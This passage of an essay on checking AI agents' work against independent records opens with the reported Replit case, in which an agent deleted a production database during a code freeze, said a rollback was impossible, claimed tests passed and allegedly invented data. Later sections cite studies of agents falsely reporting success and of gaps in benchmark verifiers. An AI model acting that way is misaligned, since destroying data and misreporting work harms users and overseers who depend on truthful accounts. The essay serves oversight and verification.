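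Lemkin then asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission. The agent said it had, and that the lost records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On July 19, Lemkin wrote that the restore function, called a rollback, had worked after all, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

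| What the agent reported | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| Something had happened that cleared the data | Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted it |
| A rollback was impossible | The rollback worked, and Replit's published guide stated that rollbacks covered database changes |
| The software's tests had passed | Lemkin said that this was false |

Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data and reports to cover up faults. He said it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. He had it write an apology, then complained that the letter left out the worst facts.

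The false statement about the rollback may have been an honest error, since SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The message that "something happened" is harder to explain as an honest error, because the agent had run the command itself. But the command may no longer have been in the text the model was working from, and the public record does not show whether it was.

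The confession was also the agent's own account. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and had then run the command that destroyed the data. If the database was already empty, that command does not explain what emptied it. Lemkin did not publish the full sequence of events or his exact instructions, as The Stack points out, so outsiders cannot check the agent's account. The number of lost records also seems to have come from the agent.

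Masad's statement is much better evidence of the deletion, because Replit ran the service, could examine its own records and had no commercial reason to admit a failure that had not happened. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent even when it said it had deleted the database. He could have tried the rollback, or asked Replit's staff, before accepting that the data was gone.

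## Checking an AI agent's work against records it does not control

Replit's chief executive could determine what had happened to Lemkin's database because Replit kept its own records. Before an AI agent starts work, a reviewer can decide what must be true at the end, then check it afterward in records the agent cannot change.

The steps below adapt the PCAOB's confirmation standard to AI agents by analogy. They are not an established standard, although researchers have tested several of the parts separately. A system of record is the system whose entries settle whether something happened, such as a payment company's ledger.

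| Step | Counterpart in an audit | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the claims that matter | Identify the information to verify | The reviewer checks only what the agent chose to mention |
| 2. Find the system of record for each claim | Choose a confirming party that knows the answer | The reviewer compares the agent's report with the agent's own notes |
| 3. Locate it without the agent's help | Check the confirming party's address | The reviewer opens the wrong account |
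| 4. Query it with the reviewer's own read-only credentials | Send the request and receive the reply directly, or read the bank's records | The agent filters or rewrites the answer |
| 5. Compare both ways | Test existence and completeness | Nobody notices actions that nobody requested |
| 6. Follow up differences | Investigate exceptions with outside information | The agent explains them away |
| 7. Use other tests where no outside record exists | Perform alternative procedures | The reviewer accepts the report for lack of anything better |

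### From the claims to the ledger

Suppose the furniture maker has sold a batch of chairs with weak legs. A manager approves 200 refunds, totalling $18,400, and tells an AI agent to pay them through the company's payment processor. The agent reports that it has made all 200.

The reviewer should take the claims to check from the task, not from the agent's report. The task requires that every customer on the list get the approved amount and that nobody else get anything, but the report covers only the first requirement. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, uses two software engineering terms for this distinction. The postcondition is the requested change, and the frame condition is that everything else stays the same.

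The manager should keep the approved list where the agent can read it but not edit it. Otherwise, an agent that skipped a customer could also remove that customer's name from the list, and its work would match the list.

The processor's ledger is the system of record for both parts of the task. The reviewer can't rely on the furniture maker's own books, because the agent also enters the refunds there. The reviewer would check the mail provider's records if the agent had emailed apologies, or the service that stores the code if it had changed the company's website.

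The reviewer should find the ledger through the company's contract with the processor or an old invoice, not through a link in the agent's summary, because even an honest agent can link to the wrong page. Payment companies usually offer a test mode, in which programmers can practise without moving money, and the refund list at Fintoc, a payments company, covers only the mode in use. An agent that had worked in test mode by mistake could link to a genuine page on the processor's website showing 200 successful practice refunds.

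### Running the query

At this step the agent must not be able to edit the record, choose the query or relay the answer.

An agent that makes refunds has to be able to add entries to the ledger, but it should not be able to change or delete them afterwards. Some processors prevent everyone from making changes. For example, *Retrieve Refunds*, Pay Advantage's guide for programmers, notes that users can cancel a refund but cannot modify it. Where a service lets administrators delete records, the agent should not have an administrator's login.

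The reviewer needs a separate, read-only login. Mollie's *List all refunds* describes a permission called "refunds.read", which a company could give a reviewer without also letting them pay anyone. A reviewer who borrows the agent's login might see only what that login can see, like an auditor using the finance director's bank password.

A less obvious way for an agent to control the answer is to choose the query. If the agent suggests looking at refunds from December 1 to 10, the reviewer won't see a refund it made on December 11. Asking about the 200 customers by name would be just as bad, because the results would leave out payments to anyone else. The reviewer should ask for every refund from the account since the agent started work.

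Even a well-chosen query can return an incomplete list. Mollie sends 50 refunds at a time unless the user asks for more, and never more than 250. At the default setting, a reviewer would have to request four pages to see 196 refunds. Fintoc sends 30 by default, and Pay Advantage always returns the first page of its list. Fintoc's date filters use Coordinated Universal Time, so a refund made in New York at 8 p.m. on December 10 would count as December 11.

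Finally, the answer should go straight to the reviewer's computer. If the reviewer asks the agent to download the ledger and paste it into a message, the agent could alter it first, just as a finance director could alter a bank letter kept in the director's own folder.

### Two hundred refunds, eleven exceptions

The processor's ledger shows 196 refunds. A program the reviewer controls matches them with the approved list.

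| Result of the match | On the approved list | In the processor's ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Right customer, right amount | 191 | 191 |
| Right customer, wrong amount | 3 | 3 |
| On the list, no refund | 6 | None |
| Refund to somebody not on the list | None | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 196 |

The 11 exceptions are six missing refunds, three wrong amounts and two extra payments. The reviewer finds the first two kinds by checking each refund on the list against the ledger, which tests whether the reported refunds exist. The two extra payments appear only when the reviewer checks each payment in the ledger against the list, which tests whether the agent's report was complete.

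Comparing the totals would reveal much less. The counts differ by only four, because the two extra payments partly offset the six missing ones. The dollar totals might not differ at all. If the six missing refunds came to $552, the agent overpaid the three customers by a total of $152, and the two strangers received $400, the ledger would also total $18,400.

Checking a sample is not much better. Nine of the 200 refunds on the list are faulty, counting the missing ones and the wrong amounts. Suppose the reviewer picks 20 at random and looks each one up. The first faulty refund has a 180 in 200 chance of being among the 180 that the reviewer does not pick. If it is, the second has a 179 in 199 chance, and so on through the ninth:

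(180 × 179 × 178 × … × 172) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × … × 192) ≈ 0.38

The reviewer would therefore see 20 correct refunds about 38 percent of the time, and would need a sample of 56 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one faulty refund. No sample from the list could reveal the two extra payments, because their recipients are not on it. A sample from the ledger might include those payments but could not reveal the six missing refunds.

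Auditors sample because each confirmation letter takes someone's time. A computer can compare 200 refunds with 196 in well under a second, so sampling is unnecessary here.

The program still has to match the entries properly. If it only checks whether each listed customer received the right amount, it will miss a customer whom the agent refunded twice. Stripe's *List all refunds* shows a reply in which each refund has its own ID and the ID of the original charge. The reviewer can use the charge ID to match each refund to a purchase, then require exactly one refund per purchase.

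### Following up the differences

A missing refund may just be late. Fintoc labels refunds as pending, in progress, succeeded, failed or canceled, so a query limited to successful refunds would leave out one that the bank is still processing. Waiting does not always settle whether a refund went through. Pay Advantage warns its users that a refund is "never effectively successful, it just hasn't failed". The reviewer should check again after a few days and record the date of each check.

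The error behind the three wrong amounts could be in the approved list. The manager may have agreed a larger refund with one customer by email and forgotten to update the list. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) guards against a similar error in tests of agents by comparing an agent's claim of success with a fresh grading of the work, because a low recorded score might be the grader's mistake.

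The reviewer needs to know who made the two extra payments. Many online services keep an audit log of which login did what and when. The log can show whether the payments came from the agent or from an employee working on the same day only if the two use separate logins.

The agent's explanation can help the reviewer decide where to look, but the reviewer should check it against other evidence, as an auditor does when the company explains an exception. If the agent says that the two strangers were customers who had changed their names, the reviewer can check the original charges to see whether those people had bought chairs.

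After the agent tries to fix the errors, the reviewer should rerun the whole query. The rerun also shows whether the agent paid anyone a second time while correcting the first mistake. Yang and colleagues recommend that a coding agent's correction name the claim it revises, keep the work that is still supported, and state what remains to be done and which record would confirm it. For the refunds, the agent would list the six customers by name and point to the ledger instead of writing that "all issues are now resolved".

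### Benchmarks that grade the final database

The comparison is the best-tested part of the procedure. AI researchers use it to score agents on simulated jobs, where they know in advance what the records should look like at the end. An influential example is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up the shop's or airline's rules and changes a database. The software then compares the final database with the correct one, regardless of what the agent says in its closing message.

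Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the current version, extends the method to banking. It checks whether the agent opened a dispute, froze a card or issued a credit, however convincing the conversation sounded.

The final database can match the expected one even when the agent has not done the work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the original airline tasks. In some of these tasks, a customer asks for a refund the rules do not allow, so the database should stay unchanged. An agent that does nothing passes such a task without looking up the ticket or telling the customer that the refund is refused, as a good agent would.

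An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found that 27 to 78 percent of agents' successes on τ-bench, depending on the model, involved a violation, such as a breach of the company's policy. Yao and colleagues had themselves cautioned that a pass was necessary but not sufficient for success. The furniture maker's agent might pay all 200 customers correctly but wrongly tell half of them that they had to send the chairs back, and the processor's ledger would show only the correct payments.

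The answer key may also contain errors. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks keeps only 26 of the original 50. The others had faults such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, or an answer that required cancelling a flight against the rules. Researchers around the world had used these tasks to compare agents, so a manager's hastily typed list of 200 refunds probably contains errors too.

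### Why the comparison must go both ways

Abrich's experiment gives the clearest evidence for checking what the agent was not supposed to change. It used AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps and whose tests inspect the database after an agent finishes. Abrich deliberately spoiled correct runs.

In 168 runs, the spoiled version left out some of the work or entered a wrong value, and AppWorld's tests rejected all 168. In another 48, it repeated the last action. Often the repeat had no further effect, but in six runs it made an extra change that the tests accepted. One task was to ask coworkers for their share of a dinner bill. The correct run sent three payment requests and the spoiled one sent four, two of them to the same person. The tests matched requests to people by name, so they counted those two as one.

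Once the tests also required the right number of new requests, they rejected all six spoiled runs and passed the six correct ones.

A second benchmark, WorkArena, tests agents on office software. When its checking program ran once, after the agent submitted a form, it passed all 36 runs in which the agent had filled in a field nobody had mentioned.

Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests' code, so the results show that the gaps exist but not how often agents make such errors. The dinner error is realistic, though. In AppWorld's published runs, agents made the same payment request twice in 29 failed attempts. An agent that gets no clear reply from a payment processor may well try again.

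Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, check the frame condition more thoroughly. Their software copies every table in the database before the agent starts and again after it stops, then sorts the differences:

- added = entries in the second copy but not the first
- deleted = entries in the first copy but not the second
- modified = entries with the same ID but different contents

It compares all three with the changes the task called for, including how many there should be. Pysklo and colleagues built 224 tasks this way, using replicas of four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. Only the agent works in each replica, so it must have caused every difference. At a real company, employees are also changing the same records, so the reviewer would need the service's audit log to separate their changes from the agent's.

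A check against a real record can also mislead if it is made too early and only once. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to repair a database while an outside program brought the fault back about once a second. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported the fault fixed after running a test that succeeded in the brief moment before the fault returned. The benchmark's outcome checks caught all 11 false reports.

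The reviewer can be another AI model, as long as it has the right evidence. The AI judges in Advani's tests did poorly even with the full task specification, which described what should have happened but not what actually happened. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a judge accepted false progress at a rate of 0.44 on a task where the measure of success was hidden from it, and at a rate of zero on a task where it could see whether the work met the specification. The agent's own verdict was still wrong at a rate of 0.50 on the second task. This was one comparison with three repetitions, but it suggests giving an AI reviewer the processor's ledger before looking for a more capable reviewer.

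### Tests on the reviewer's machine and signed builds

The usual evidence that software works is a test, since there is no record like the processor's ledger to settle the question. The agent should not be able to choose the test or edit its result.

Terminal-Bench 3.0, a benchmark of difficult computer tasks, runs the agent and the tests in separate containers, which are sealed-off software environments. When the agent stops, the benchmark copies its files to the second container and tests them there. This prevents many kinds of cheating. The files are also saved, so the organisers can mark them again if they later correct a test.

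Tests that an agent cannot tamper with can still be flawed, so they may need checking too. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in an earlier version of a benchmark, including tests that checked too little. After they fixed the tasks, some agents' scores rose by as much as 12 percentage points, though the ranking of the agents barely changed.

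Suppose the agent has rewritten the furniture maker's online checkout, and the new code passes the reviewer's tests. The reviewer still doesn't know whether the program running on the website came from that code. Build provenance can help. It is a signed record of who or what built the program, how, and from which inputs. The system that turned the code into a working program makes this record.

The main specification is SLSA, a set of guidelines that the software industry developed to protect programs from tampering. One of its examples is an attack on Codecov, in which somebody used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to where customers downloaded the company's software. Provenance would have shown that the file had not come from the expected code through the expected process. SLSA states that it does not show whether the programmers wrote secure code, and that it does not stop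 a company from deliberately building something malicious. The agent's checkout could have flawless provenance and still charge customers twice.

Some fields in a signed record are also more reliable than others. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* advises companies to document which fields the build platform measures itself and which the build job reports. An agent that controls the job could fill in the fields the job reports, and the platform would sign them along with the rest.

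### Signed receipts for an agent's actions

A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. The record can still be false, for example if a dishonest bank clerk uses a valid key to sign a false balance. So anyone checking a signed record of an agent's work should first ask who holds the key.

In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the records come from the runtime, the software that runs the agent's tools. When the agent asks to search a mailbox, for example, the runtime does the search and creates a receipt listing the tool's name, the time, the number of results, and hashes of the request and reply. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data gives a different code. The runtime signs the receipt with a key the AI model has no access to. If the model then reports five emails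 when the search found three, a program can catch the difference.

Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. The system caught 94.2 percent of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6 percent of wrong counts, and it added less than 15 milliseconds to each response. The errors were planted in otherwise correct answers, so agents' natural mistakes might be harder to find.

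In the published design, the signature covers the hash of the tool's reply but not the separate field for the number of results, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Someone able to edit the stored receipts could change a 3 to a 5 in that field, and a reviewer would notice only by checking the original reply.

More importantly, the runtime usually belongs to whoever operates the agent. That is fine if the furniture maker runs the agent itself and wants to catch the model's errors. It is a problem if an outside firm runs the agent, because that firm holds the key and might want to hide a failure.

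Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the key to the service on the other side. This is the closest existing proposal to an audit confirmation. For a refund, the design would work like this:

1. The agent asks the payment processor for the refund and shows a signed token, a digital pass that also contains the furniture maker's public encryption key.
2. The processor checks the token and makes the refund, or refuses.
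3. It writes a receipt giving the type of action, the time, the outcome, and hashes of the request and reply.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the furniture maker can read it, signs it and sends it to a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite.
5. The furniture maker looks up the receipts for its token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor the firm that runs it ever has the processor's key, so neither can forge a receipt. Making a receipt on a laptop took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to the log.

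The receipt contains less than a bank's letter would. It gives only hashes of the request and reply, so it does not itself show that the refund was for $92. To confirm the amount, the furniture maker would need the original request to compare with the hash, unless the processor had added the amount in an optional field.

Figuera acknowledges other limits. If the agent acts without calling a participating service, there will be no receipt. The log might return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and all ten would pass every check. The design also assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services have no reason to start issuing receipts without a legal requirement or commercial reward. For now, the reviewer of the 200 refunds would do better to read the processor's ledger, which already exists.

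*Notarized Agents* compares the design with seven others and concludes that none has the service sign the receipts. This is not quite fair to one of them, Signet, because the paper also describes a version in which the server signs its responses with its own key. Most of the others leave the signing to the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs.

Payment companies instead need to prove that a customer agreed to what an agent bought. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out signed "mandates" and receipts, one pair for the purchase and one for the payment, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute. Its stated purpose is to provide supporting evidence of who is accountable and liable. In the version PayPal describes, the merchant signs the shopping cart to guarantee that it will supply the goods, and the customer signs the cart to approve it. Under UCP, a related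 standard for online shopping, people are expected to retrieve and verify these mandates days or even months later.

A mandate is more like the manager's approved list than the processor's ledger. It records what the agent had permission to do, so the reviewer still has to find out what the agent did.

| Method | Who makes the record | What a good result shows | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the final database | The test environment | The stored data match the expected result | Tested on simulated jobs |
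| A provider's audit log | The outside service | Which login did what, and when | Ordinary business practice |
| Tests on a separate machine | The reviewer | The files passed those particular tests | In use in benchmarks |
| Build provenance | The build platform | Which code and process produced a program | Published industry specification |
| Runtime receipts (Basu) | The software running the agent | A tool call happened and returned a certain reply | Tested with planted errors |
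| Service receipts (Figuera) | The outside service | The service recorded this request and outcome | Proposal with a working prototype |
| Payment mandates (AP2) | The customer and the merchant | What they agreed to | Published protocol |
| The seven-step review | The reviewer, from outside records | The agent's work matches the task in both directions | Analogy with auditing, untested as a whole |

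### Records that repeat what the agent entered

An outside company may store a record without knowing whether it is true. Suppose the agent has to arrange for a carrier to collect the broken chairs, and it marks each collection as "done" in the carrier's online system. The carrier keeps the record, and the agent cannot edit it later. But if no driver has scanned the chairs, the entry shows only what the agent reported.

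The same record can contain both kinds of information. In the processor's ledger, the amount and date of a $92 refund come from the processor, which paid the money to a certain card. A note such as "customer sent photo of broken leg" comes from whoever requested the refund, and the processor doesn't know whether the chair was broken. The reviewer therefore has to ask how the outside party would know the information in each field.

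A bank confirming a deposit has the same limitation, since it doesn't know how the company earned the money. But auditors usually write to a party with its own interest in the answer, such as a customer who would object to a false debt. Many of the services an agent uses just carry out instructions, and would process a mistaken refund the same way as a correct one. The customers who received refunds would be a better source on whether they were owed them, though few would report being overpaid.

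### Irreversible actions, cost and privacy

By the time the reviewer finds the two extra payments, the money may be gone. A program the agent cannot change can make the same comparison before any money is sent. It checks each refund the agent prepares against the approved list and sends only exact matches to the processor, once each. This would have stopped the three wrong amounts and the two extra payments. It would not have caught the six missing refunds, because there was no request to stop, so the furniture maker still needs the later review as well.

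Auditors usually arrive after the transactions, and they cannot take away the finance director's power to make payments. But the furniture maker can decide what its agent can do, and it can stop the agent while somebody investigates a problem. The more harmful and permanent an action would be, the less the company should rely on checking afterwards. For example, a company whose agent can delete a database needs a backup that the agent cannot access.

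A check takes little work once it is running, but somebody has to set up a login and write a comparison for every service the agent uses. If an agent works with thirty services, its reviewer could have the same trouble, on a smaller scale, that the CFTC had maintaining its bank logins. The company can start with the services that move money or hold records it could not replace.

When there are too many reports to check them all, a simple program can help choose which ones to check. Advani trained one on the words in agents' reports, using runs whose true outcome was known. For the same number of reports flagged for human review, it found four to eight times as many false claims of success as the best AI judge. The program only sorts the reports, so someone still has to look at the database. It might also do worse on a kind of work that was not in its training data.

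Read-only access also lets the reviewer see other people's information. The processor's ledger may include every refund the furniture maker has made, with customers' details. Permission to view only refunds is better than access to the whole account, and the comparison program can show the reviewer just the 11 exceptions. Figuera's receipts are encrypted for a similar reason, but the public log still reveals which service signed each one, and anyone who obtains the agent's token can find all the receipts linked to it.

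### Work that leaves no outside trace

Suppose the manager also asks the agent to read 1,000 customer complaints and find out whether any other chairs have weak legs. The agent reports that it has read them all and that only one batch was affected. No outside party has a record that shows whether the report is right.

The log kept by the agent's runtime can show which complaints the agent opened, the kind of check that Smyth and colleagues used. But it cannot show whether the agent understood them.

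A checker can repeat some parts of an agent's analysis. When the runtime cannot record an agent's tool calls, Basu proposes opening every web page the agent cites, rerunning its calculations and looking for impossible dates. In the tests, opening the pages independently of the agent caught 78.4 percent of invented web addresses. The furniture maker could likewise count the complaints about each chair model again.

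Judgments are harder to repeat, so a sample makes sense for them. If the agent has misread 10 percent of the complaints, a reviewer who rereads 30 chosen at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.9³⁰). The sample is much less useful for finding a rare but important complaint. If only one of the thousand customers has reported an injury, the reviewer has a 3 percent chance of picking that letter.

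The manager could also add ten invented letters complaining about a different chair before the agent begins, much as Yeary sent customers wrong balances. If the agent misses four of them, it has probably missed real complaints too. Finding all ten would be encouraging, but the invented letters may be easier to spot than the real ones, and someone has to remember to remove them afterward.

It also helps to ask for a report that is easier to check. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents state what their actions establish and separately list the checks they have not done. For example, an agent might report, "I opened 940 complaints, searched them for the word 'leg' and read the 85 that contained it." A reviewer can then confirm the 940 against the log, use a program to repeat the search, and read a few of the 855 complaints the agent set aside, perhaps starting with those that mention a fall.
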